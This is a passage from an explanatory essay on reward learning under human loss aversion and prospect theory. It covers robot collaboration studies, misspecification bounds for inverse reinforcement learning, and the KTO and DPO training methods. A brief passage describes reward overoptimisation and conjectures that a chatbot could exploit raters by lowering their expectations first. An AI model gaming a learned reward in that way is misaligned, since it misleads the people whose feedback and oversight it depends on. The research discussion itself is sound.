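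Ten people then built towers with a real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower, often reached for the cup they wanted, and had to change its plan. With the prospect-theory model, the teams finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). Participants also felt they had worked more efficiently with this version of the robot. They slightly preferred it, though the preference was just short of statistical significance.

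These results are a good reason to use prospect theory to predict what people will do. But the robot knew the rewards and probabilities in advance, so Kwon and colleagues tested prediction and collaboration, not whether a learner could infer someone's goal.

When the goal is unknown, the noisy-rational model can fit the tower data too. With β = 1, it predicts that people will choose the stable tower 75% of the time if a successful unstable tower is worth 94.5 points to them instead of 105. Perhaps people distorted the odds, or perhaps they valued the unstable tower a little less because they disliked watching a tower fall. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is true, and the right way for a robot to help might depend on the answer.

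Loss aversion also probably had nothing to do with the better predictions. In the driving task as Kwon and colleagues describe it, people could only lose money or break even, so λ would only have had the same effect as a larger β, as it does with regret. A distorted view of the odds is enough to explain why people stopped. Someone who treats a 5% risk as though it were 10%, and values money in proportion to its amount, would pay up to $50 to avoid the ticket, whatever their λ.

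In the tower task, nobody could score below zero, so λ had no effect in the model if the reference point was zero. With an exponent of 0.88, 20 sure points have a value of 14.0, while a 20% chance of 105 points has a value of 12.0. Curvature alone therefore favours the stable tower. Loss aversion could still have influenced people if they thought of the 20 points as already theirs and a collapse as losing them. Testing that would require a model with a reference point of 20.

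### Are there simpler alternatives?

A prospect-theory model has several more parameters than the noisy-rational model, and Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit them, mistaking chance patterns in a few answers for lasting traits. A designer might therefore keep the noisy-rational model and fit only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* is the main study of this approach.

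For that study, Ghosal and colleagues asked simulated people to give five pieces of feedback for each of four known goals, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. They then used that β to infer an unknown goal. Compared with fixing β at 1, this improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations by people who were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment, but it didn't help when people were optimistic. For all these biases, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias.

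Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option that is one unit worse for them than the alternative. Under the true goal, that choice has a probability of 27% at β = 1 but 0.7% at β = 5, so a learner that assumes too high a β can rule out the true goal after a few mistakes. Assuming too low a β mostly slows learning, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when in doubt.

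They also tested seven people on a grid task with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the learner's inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The user study was small, and neither it nor the simulations tested loss aversion.

A fitted β can fully stand in for loss aversion when every outcome in a question is a loss, but it fails when people trade a gain against a loss. Suppose the car asks its owner to answer as if speed and safety mattered equally, and she accepts the faster style in 38% of trials even though it is better by half a unit. No positive β fits this, so the best-fitting value is zero, and the car would ignore her answers to such questions. Ignoring them is safer than misreading them, but it discards useful information.

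A more ambitious alternative is to learn the bias from data without specifying its form. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this with a neural network that imitates how a person plans. According to *Human irrationality*, the benefit over the noisy-rational model was very limited, and the researchers attributed this to the network being less reliable than exact planning. If they are right, better networks might help more. But the learner would still need some assumption about the person, because behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a goal.

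Calibration could also help with an explicit model of loss aversion. Suppose the owner is asked to answer as if speed and safety mattered equally. If β is known to be 1, her 38% acceptance rate gives a λ of 2, which the car could use to interpret her later answers about what she really wants. If β is also unknown, the car would need at least one more kind of question. The estimate may not carry over to those later answers, because a person acting out a goal that someone else gave them may not feel its losses the way they would feel their own.

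## What goes wrong when the learner's model of the person is wrong?

A learner that tries to allow for loss aversion can get the coefficient wrong, the reference point wrong, or both. The exchange rates from the driving example show how large the resulting errors are. An owner who is used to the safer style wants x = λ·(w2/w1) units of speed before she gives up one unit of safety. A learner that assumes a coefficient of λ̂ divides x by λ̂ to estimate how she weights safety relative to speed. Its estimate is therefore the true ratio multiplied by

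λ/λ̂

Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes she is used to the faster style. It then treats the same answer as the amount of speed she would give up to gain safety, so it multiplies the answer by λ̂ instead of dividing, and its estimate is λ·λ̂ times the true ratio.

| Owner's real λ | λ the learner assumes | Reference point the learner assumes | Inferred weight of safety, compared with the true weight |
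|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Right | Correct |
| 2 | 1 | Makes no difference | Doubled |
| 1 | 2 | Right | Halved |
| 2 | 2 | Wrong side | Multiplied by 4 |

These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. Safety appears in the last column because it is what this owner stood to lose. If she had started from the faster style, ignoring her loss aversion would have doubled the weight of speed instead.

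The last row is the most awkward for a designer, because a learner with exactly the right λ does worse than one that ignores loss aversion. Suppose the car is given the correct λ, which is 2, and has a probability p of using the right reference point. If it ignores loss aversion, it is always off by one doubling. If it models loss aversion, its error is zero when the reference point is right and two doublings when it is wrong, or 2(1 − p) on average. Modelling loss aversion is therefore better only if p is above one half. If large errors matter more, and we square the number of doublings before averaging, p has to be above three quarters.

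### Why doesn't more data help?

The owner weights speed and safety equally and has a λ of 2. Suppose the car considers only two hypotheses, equal weights and double weight for safety, both without loss aversion. It asks 100 times whether she would give up 1 unit of safety for 1.5 units of speed, and she accepts 38 times and refuses 62. Each refusal multiplies the odds of double weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and each acceptance divides them by the same number. She refuses 24 more times than she accepts, which brings the odds to e^12, or about 163,000 to 1 in favour of double weight, the wrong hypothesis.

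The odds grow about tenfold with every 19 further answers. The car could not detect the error from those answers, because the wrong hypothesis predicts exactly the acceptance rate that the car observes.

Giving the car more weights to choose from doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the weight of speed is correctly fixed at 1 and the car can choose any weight for safety. After 100 answers, its estimate is about 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 2.4. After 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 1.96 to 2.04. The true weight is 1, so the extra data have only narrowed the interval around an estimate that is twice the true value.

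### Keeping things as they are

If the car's model of its owner gives safety twice the weight of speed, the car will keep the safer style unless a change offers at least 2 units of speed for each unit of safety given up. By the owner's actual weights, any change that offers more than 1 unit is an improvement, so the car wrongly rejects those that offer between 1 and 2, including the one it asked her about. If she had driven in the faster style until it felt normal, she would have refused to go back in 88% of trials.

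The same car would make the opposite mistake with an owner who had started with the faster style. She would give up only half a unit of speed for a unit of safety, so the car would conclude that she values safety half as much as speed and keep the faster style. Two people with identical goals would end up with different driving styles because they started with different ones. In general, the car keeps the current style whenever the exchange rate on offer is between 1/λ and λ times the person's true rate.

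The car always refuses the trade, which is worse for its owner than her own inconsistent choices, even though she refuses 62% of the time. If her answers are independent, there is a 91% chance that she would accept at least one of five such offers, and she could then find out what the faster style is like. The car's fixed rule prevents this and keeps her reference point where it was, so her answers keep seeming to confirm the car's belief. The car never gets the answers she would give once she was used to the faster style, which would expose the mistake.

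The other errors in the table lead to different behaviour. A car that knows her λ but has the reference point on the wrong side gives safety four times the weight of speed. It won't give up a unit of safety for less than 4 units of speed, so it refuses some trades that she would usually accept on the spot. A car that assumes a λ of 2 for someone with no loss aversion changes things too readily, giving up a unit of safety for as little as half a unit of speed. This leaves her worse off both at the time and afterwards. A missed improvement can often be made later, while a loss of safety may be impossible to undo, so a designer who is unsure of λ has some reason to prefer the errors that come from ignoring it.

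### Can a small modelling error cause a large error in the goal?

A λ of 2 is a big departure from the noisy-rational model, but even a tiny error in the model can make the learner infer a badly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, proves this for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. The paper measures the modelling error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It shows that there could be a person who differs from the model by as little as we like in every situation, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

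The proof gives the person a strange bias at exactly the recorded actions. In one example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. If θ is close to 0, low numbers are best, but the person overvalues a tiny interval around one particular high number by a factor of a billion. The learner sees that number and infers that θ is close to 1. Because the interval is narrow, the bias barely changes the person's overall behaviour.

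Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and they seem right. Someone whose overall behaviour is so close to the model would almost never pick a number from the tiny interval, so the learner would have to be very unlucky with its data. Loss aversion, by contrast, shifts many choices by a moderate amount in a predictable direction.

Their more hopeful theorem puts a limit on the error. Let θ* be the true reward parameter, θ̃ the one the learner infers, and D the KL divergence between what the person does and what the learner's model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Then, on average over possible sets of data,

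(θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c)·D

The squared error in θ is at most proportional to D, so a designer who wants to halve the bound on the error itself has to cut D to a quarter.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that a learner with the correct model of the person would find a single best-fitting reward, which rules out ambiguities where different goals produce the same answers. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c, both for the real person and for the learner's model. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Even sensible behaviour can break this rule. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

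If the car knows that the weight of speed is 1 and that the weight of safety is between 1 and 2, both assumptions hold for the question about 1.5 units of speed, with c at about 0.235. D is about 0.12, so the bound on the squared error is 1.04. The theorem applies, but the car still infers a safety weight of 2 when the true weight is 1, which is a squared error of 1. If the weight of safety could be anything from 0 to 3, c would fall to about 0.04 and the bound would rise to 5.6, which is more than the largest possible squared error of 4.

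### Does loss aversion meet the assumptions?

A loss-averse person's value function has a kink at the reference point, where its slope suddenly changes. The kink causes no problem in the example above, because the question fixes which changes are gains and which are losses. She loses safety and gains speed whatever her weights are.

The kink matters when the unknown goal determines whether something is a loss. Suppose the car offers its owner a new automatic parking feature, and let θ be how much better or worse she finds the car with it. A positive θ is a gain worth θ, and a negative θ is a loss that counts as 2θ. With β = 1, the log probability that she turns the feature down falls as θ increases, at a rate of 1 just below zero and 0.5 just above it. The assumption fails because a graph that curves downwards everywhere can't start to fall more slowly.

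Log-concavity also fails if people compare outcomes with rational expectations, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. Suppose their shopper, with η = 1, λ = 2.25 and β = 1, can buy shoes for 1 unit. If the shoes are worth slightly less than 1 to her, she expects to leave without them, and she buys them in 22% of trials. If they are worth slightly more than 1, she expects to buy them, and the figure jumps to 78%, which is impossible for a log-concave curve.

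The error can stay small even when the assumption fails. With unlimited data, the half of the proof about the learner's own model is enough for the bound, so a learner that uses the plain noisy-rational model can keep the guarantee even when the person's loss aversion creates a kink. A learner that models loss aversion has the kink in its own model, so it may lose the guarantee. But its predictions could still be much better, so the possible loss of the guarantee is a poor reason to leave loss aversion out.

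### How did the bound do in experiments?

Hong and colleagues also applied the theorem to particular biases, where its guarantees are very weak. They modeled short-sightedness with a discount factor, the number that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person uses 0.97, then in one of their tasks, with five actions and a maximum reward of 4, the formula guarantees only that D is at most about 667. That bound is useless, because a D of 0.12 was enough to mislead the car.

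The experiments are more encouraging. The simplest used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The goal was worth 3, a closer stopping point was worth 1 and lava was worth nothing, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to work out the value of the goal from the behaviour of simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of a slip. The learner's error grew steadily as the person diverged further from its model of them.

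The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded moves. Some of the simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines worked, and others were still learning the game.

Ten real people also played. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were skilled would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then changed the learner's model in stages from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model got closer to the imitation.

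This is useful but limited evidence that better models of people lead to better inferences. None of the experiments included loss aversion, and each task had only one unknown number. In the test with real players, every version of the model lay on a straight path towards the right answer, whereas a designer who adds loss aversion with the wrong reference point moves away from it.

### Which departures are harmless?

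Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They argue that Hong and colleagues' measure of error is misleading, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour. They also point out that real data rarely single out one reward function. They therefore judge an inferred reward by the behaviour it would lead to, asking whether, given unlimited data, it has the same best behaviour as the true reward and whether it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order.

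For the noisy-rational model, they found that the learner identifies the best behaviour exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often in every situation. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. For example, someone who picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random doesn't fit the noisy-rational formula, but the learner will still find the right behaviour.

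Getting the whole ranking right is much harder, and the only mistake the model tolerates is a wrong β. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no mistakes by either standard.

Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work, but their condition is general enough to apply to loss aversion. The car owner fails it because she picks the faster style only 38% of the time, even though it is better by her own weights. If every outcome is a loss, however, λ only acts like a larger β. The last two rows of the table apply the condition to loss aversion, and the other rows are Skalse and Abate's results.

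| How the person departs from the noisy-rational model | Best behaviour right? | Whole ranking right? |
|---|---|---|
| Different β | Yes | Yes |
| Other random errors, best action still the most common | Yes | Not in general |
| Different discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Different beliefs about what actions lead to | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Loss aversion, every outcome a loss | Yes | Yes |
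| Loss aversion, gains traded against losses | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The closer the choice, the less loss aversion it takes to break the condition. If the owner could gain 1.1 units of speed for 1 unit of safety, a λ of 1.2 would make her usually refuse a change that is good for her. If she could gain 3 units, λ would have to be above 3. A learner that asks only about lopsided trades is therefore unlikely to misjudge which option is better for her, but it also learns less about her exact weights.

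Skalse and Abate measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how badly a machine could do by pursuing one instead of the other. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, its error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. This result builds on their earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

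Even such a small mistake can matter. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, and its inferred reward includes a bonus of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At 0.99, the discounted penalty is exactly 990, so the two cancel without affecting the predicted behaviour. At 0.98, the discounted penalty is only 980, so entering the room seems to bring a net gain of 10. If the true rewards are around 1, this false gain would outweigh them. The bonus and penalty could also be a thousand times larger and still cancel at 0.99.

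The steady results in Hong and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this because the two papers study different problems. Hong and colleagues let the learner choose only the value of one goal or the position of one landing pad, so it could not invent a bonus and a matching penalty. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and ask about the worst one that fits. They report that most of their results hardly change when they add assumptions about which rewards are plausible. Even so, a learner that estimates only a few weights is in a better position than one that can assign any number to any event.

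Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model can guarantee a small error in the reward after a small change in the person's behaviour, but this theorem is easier to discount. The proof relies on people with very weak preferences. Someone who values A 0.001 units more than B picks A in 50.025% of trials, and someone with the opposite preference picks it in 49.975%, so a very slight bias could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such weak preferences are unlikely, and misreading them would usually do little harm.

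### Wrong goals and false confidence

A learner can be wrong about the goal or wrong about how sure it should be, and these errors don't always occur together. Suppose someone has no loss aversion and a β of 1, and picks A over B in seven out of ten trials. A learner that has to decide whether A is better by one unit or B is better by one unit should give odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of A. If it assumes a β of 5, it still gets the goal right, but its odds of about 485 million to 1 are far too confident. The car that ignored its owner's loss aversion made both errors.

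*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a general trade-off between the two errors. A more restrictive model of the person reduces the error that the learner can measure but adds an unknown error from the model itself. If the car fixes λ at 1, it can report that the weight of safety is between 1.96 and 2.04 after 10,000 answers. If it allows any λ from 1 to 2, it can only narrow the weight to between about 1 and 2, but this less precise range contains the true value.

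False confidence does the most harm when it stops the learner from asking more questions or handing a decision back to the person. A car that assigns a 53% probability to equal weights has good reason to ask again, but at odds of 163,000 to 1, another question hardly seems worth the owner's time.

How much harm a wrong goal does depends on the options available to the machine. Suppose a designer can choose any combination for which speed² + safety² = 100, so that each extra unit of safety reduces speed by more than the last. The owner, who weights the two equally, would do best with about 7.1 units of each, for a total of 14.1. If the designer gives safety double weight, the total is 13.4, only 5% below the best. If the designer gives it four times the weight, the total is 12.1, which is 14% below the best.

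The loss is much larger if the exchange rate between speed and safety is fixed, because a moderate error in the weights can then move the design from one extreme to the other. Say the car must meet a legal minimum of speed and safety, and beyond that the designer can add 15 units of speed, 10 units of safety, or any mixture in between. If the owner weights the two equally, the best design adds only speed. A designer who mistakenly gives safety double weight will add only safety, and the owner's gain falls by a third, from 15 to 10.

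Strong optimisation can do further damage by finding options that nobody had in mind when they gave the feedback. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is what people really find acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that the feedback happened to reward, and α is the share that the learner got right. With α = 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.72, and beats an answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1, which scores 0.60. A wider search might turn up an answer with q = 0.3 and s = 3. It scores 0.84 and wins, although it is the worst of the three. (These figures are invented.)

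Language models show the same pattern when developers train them to score well on a learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the score from the learned reward keeps rising as training continues, while the score from a more trusted reward model first improves and then gets worse.

Loss aversion might contribute to such failures, but not obviously. In the driving example, it distorts the weights on speed and safety, so the car still pursues two things the owner wants, but in the wrong proportions. The danger would be greater if a reference point affected the feedback in a way the machine could exploit. For instance, if people judged the end of an answer against expectations formed at the beginning, a chatbot might score well by lowering those expectations first. This is a conjecture, and the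 general evidence on language models doesn't show whether it happens.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model has to be reliable in the areas that optimisation will lead to, as well as on the existing answers. One remedy it discusses is penalising options where the estimated reward is less trustworthy. This can help when the learner can detect its uncertainty, for instance because it has few answers about a certain kind of option. But if the learner calculates its uncertainty from a model that leaves out loss aversion, the penalty shrinks as answers accumulate, even though the error in the weights stays the same.

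## What do prospect-theory training methods for language models show?

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a method of training language models that takes its name and the shape of its central formula from prospect theory. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that it often did as well as the standard methods or better. KTO's default settings contain no loss aversion, and its reference point is a property of the model in training, not of the people who rate its answers. The result therefore does not show that modelling loss aversion helps a machine learn what people want.

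### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than the pairs of answers that most training methods use.

The method uses two copies of a language model. The original stays fixed while training changes the other. The implied reward of an answer y to a question x is

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. For example, if training has made each of an answer's 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) about 6% more likely, r is about 12.

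The reference point, z₀, is in theory the KL divergence between the two models, which equals the average implied reward of the answers the trained model would write. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it from a small batch of examples. It pairs each question with the answer to a different question and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO sets z₀ to zero. For example, four mismatched pairs with implied rewards of 5, −1, 3 and 1 would give a z₀ of 2.

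An S-shaped curve, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), then turns the implied reward into a value:

v = λ_D·σ(β·(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and v = λ_U·σ(β·(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

The loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce, is λ_D − v for a desirable answer and λ_U − v for an undesirable one. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this curve because the exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's function made training unstable. The β in these formulas, which is different from the rationality coefficient, sets how quickly the curve flattens and is usually 0.1.

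Suppose r = 12, z₀ = 2 and β = 0.1. If the user liked the answer, the input to the curve is 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1, which gives a value of 0.73 and a loss of 0.27. Training reduces this loss by making the answer more likely. If the user disliked the answer, the input is −1, so the value is 0.27 and the loss is 0.73, and training makes the answer less likely.

The strength of the push is λ·β·σ·(1 − σ), or about 0.02 in both cases. It is greatest when r equals z₀ and weakens equally on either side. An answer 10 units from the reference point gets 79% of the maximum push, and one 50 units away gets only 3%. Answers that the model has already learned therefore have little effect on KTO training, as do answers whose labels strongly contradict what it has learned. Some of those contradictory labels are probably wrong.

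In prospect theory, the reference point determines whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. In KTO, the user's label determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and the reference point, z₀, only affects how strongly training changes that likelihood. Setting z₀ to zero in the example would weaken the effect of training by about a tenth.

### Where is the loss aversion?

Because the curve is symmetric and the default weights are equal, a thumbs-down counts as much as a thumbs-up. A developer could make λ_U larger than λ_D, but this would still differ from prospect theory's loss aversion because the weight depends on the label. A good answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its implied reward is below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The weights would correspond to the usual λ only once training had moved every good answer above the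 reference point and every bad one below it.

Their recommended settings go the other way. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples, they advise keeping

(λ_D·n_D) / (λ_U·n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. With ten bad examples for every good one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Most of that compensates for the imbalance, but what remains gives good answers up to 50% more weight. Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 would put the ratio at 0.44. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that weighting bad answers more heavily might suit a task such as preventing toxic output. The weights therefore express a developer's priorities, and nobody estimated them from the raters.

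Later descriptions often miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should affect training more than a thumbs-up, but gives equal weights as the default. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes KTO's losses as asymmetric because of loss aversion. *ToolRec* (2026), which applies KTO to query suggestions in on-device assistants, presents the two weights as a model of human loss aversion.

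Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of the formula by training a model derived from Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a large collection of ranked answers. They split each pair of answers into one good and one bad example, which gave equal numbers of each. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and BBH is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
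| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO, λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| KTO, λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO with a concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Halving λ_D makes a bad answer count twice as much as a good one, which is the closest of these settings to the usual estimate of loss aversion in people. This lowered the BBH score by 22 points. But doubling λ_D also lowered both scores, and halving it slightly raised the score on a coding test, from 30.9 to 32.2. The best weights seem to depend on the test, so we can't infer from these results how loss averse the raters were.

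The evidence that the reference point matters is weaker than it looks. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 problems. If that was the size of the test, the model solved eight fewer problems without the reference point, a difference that could easily be chance. Switching to a concave curve had a larger effect, and that result is more informative because DPO uses the concave curve.

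### Is DPO a model of human judgement?

DPO starts from the usual two steps of fitting a reward with the Bradley-Terry model and training the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The ideal result of this training has a known formula. The probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Turning the formula round gives

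reward = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the question

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. DPO can therefore train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β·r(preferred) − β·r(rejected))

If the implied reward is 12 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31. The rejected answer's reward serves as the reference point, as z₀ does in the KTO example.

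Ethayarajh and colleagues use this likeness to define a wider class, which they call human-aware losses. A method belongs to the class if its loss can be written as an average of

a·v(r − the average r of some reference answers)

plus a constant. The function v must never decrease, and a is a nonzero number that can depend on the example but not on the model. For DPO, the only reference answer is the rejected one, v is log σ, and a is −1. They prove that the clipped form of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also belongs to the class.

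DPO's curve is loss averse. Measured from zero, a gain of 1 is worth 0.38 and a loss of 1 is worth −0.62, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.6. For changes of 2, the ratio is 2.5. With default settings, KTO's ratio is 1 for changes of any size. But DPO's curve is derived from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the rater has no reference point and makes only random errors, so its resemblance to the prospect-theory curve can't be evidence that raters are loss averse.

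The class is also very broad, because it doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. Even the straight-line version of KTO belongs to it, although that version scored 6.1 on BBH. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" programs and doesn't mean that the formula fully captures human behaviour.

"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares two methods whose loss functions resemble prospect theory, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two whose loss functions do not, on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The first two did at least as well at every size, but the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Because the four methods also differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show that the resemblance to prospect theory caused the difference.

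The S-shaped curve, which treats gains and losses alike, beat the concave one in image generation too. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on likes and dislikes using three curve shapes, and the S-shape worked best. They called any concave curve "loss-averse". They also said it was unclear whether the assumptions of prospect theory, apart from the reference point, applied to their setting.

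### What can a comparison hide?

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict exactly the same choices between answers but imply different values in the sense of prospect theory. This is a theoretical reason not to rely on comparisons alone.

Suppose one person values two answers at 1 and 0, and another values them at −2 and −3. Both have a reference point of zero, and β is 1. The answers differ by 1 for each person, so both people choose the first answer in 73% of trials. The S-shaped curve maps the first person's values to 0.73 and 0.50, and the second's to 0.12 and 0.05. Their comparisons are identical even though the first person is reasonably content with either answer and the second is disappointed by both.

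The proof holds the reference point fixed. If the reference point were the average reward of the possible answers, it would fall as their rewards fell, and the difference would disappear. The ambiguity doesn't change which answer is best, so it matters mainly to a developer who wants to know how satisfied people are.

Rating each answer separately could show a difference that comparisons miss, because the first person might give both answers a thumbs-up and the second might give both a thumbs-down. Most of the experiments instead labelled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad, so the better of two disappointing answers still counted as good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. Because of this labelling, KTO's advantage in those experiments can't have come from information about which answers had satisfied people.

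They suggest that the theorem might explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the results than when GPT-4 did. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to a set of reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. However, the two leads differ by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 if we treat the samples as independent, so the larger lead with human judges may be due to chance.

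### Whose answer wins when raters disagree?

Another theorem concerns contradictory labels. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. The ideal DPO model then has

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

If 51% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the first factor is about 1.5. If the original model was three times as likely to write B as A, the trained model is still about twice as likely to write B, even though most raters prefer A. With a 60% majority, the factor is about 58, so the trained model would favour B only if the original favoured it by more than 58 to 1. The problem is therefore most likely when raters are almost evenly split.

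Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update instead makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. But they compare DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO update. DPO also moves towards A at first in this example, and stops when the evidence from the raters balances the pull of the original model. KTO's formula has no such stopping point, so further training would keep moving the model towards A even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

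The theorem also requires good and bad labels to have equal weight. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but bad labels count double. The 40% who mark A down then outweigh the 60% who mark it up. Training pushes against both answers, and if the original model favours B by more than 4 to 1, the first update makes A relatively less likely. In this case, adding human-like loss aversion removes the theorem's protection.

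### Does better performance support the psychology?

Ethayarajh and colleagues make a good practical case for KTO. On Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone beat DPO alone, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion. On the smaller Pythia models, the two did not differ significantly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO also outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples, provided they adjusted the weights. In another test, they kept only one answer per question, which removed 72% of the training data. KTO trained on what remained won 63.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, while DPO trained on all the pairs won 60.0%.

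The KTO paper also makes a more modest psychological claim than the method's name suggests. It says that the value function for money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text, that no single loss is best everywhere, and that researchers still need to find out which reference points people use. It defends its estimate of z₀ by arguing that people don't see all of a model's possible answers either, and may give too much weight to those they rated recently. The analogy is reasonable, but the study didn't ask raters what they expected or test whether changing those expectations changed their labels.

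KTO also works on labels that don't come from people. GPT-4 labelled the answers in UltraFeedback, the data behind the table of scores. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, used automatic tests to label whole programs, and each function in them, as good or bad, then applied a KTO loss at both levels. On the hard part of a coding benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary KTO. The absolute gain was small, because the original model had solved only 5.4% of those problems. When a language model supplied the function labels instead of the tests, it labelled too many functions as failures and training went worse.

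A test that runs code has no expectations and feels no losses, so if KTO's formula helps when such tests supply the feedback, the benefit must come from something else. One plausible source is KTO's tendency to ignore extreme examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the same explanation for KTO's success with noisy human labels. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are difficult but important, so they expect DPO to do better when comparisons are sufficiently clean and consistent.

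High scores on mathematics or coding also do not show that a learner has recovered a person's goal, because a model can get better at arithmetic without understanding its raters' values any better. In the simulations described earlier, researchers knew the true reward and could measure how close the learner came to it, but the KTO experiments had no such measure.

### A theory of perceived probability

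KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people don't see a language model's probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, brings it back to explain why models usually do better when they train on answers they have just written (online training) than when they train on a fixed collection (offline training). The paper argues that fresh answers better match people's impression of what the model can produce, although people overestimate the chance of unusually good or bad answers.

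They prove that the clipping in PPO, which limits the size of each update, is a special case of a sampling rule that reproduces this distortion. They apply the idea to other methods by regularly replacing the fixed original model with a recent copy of the model being trained and limiting how much each token's probability can change.

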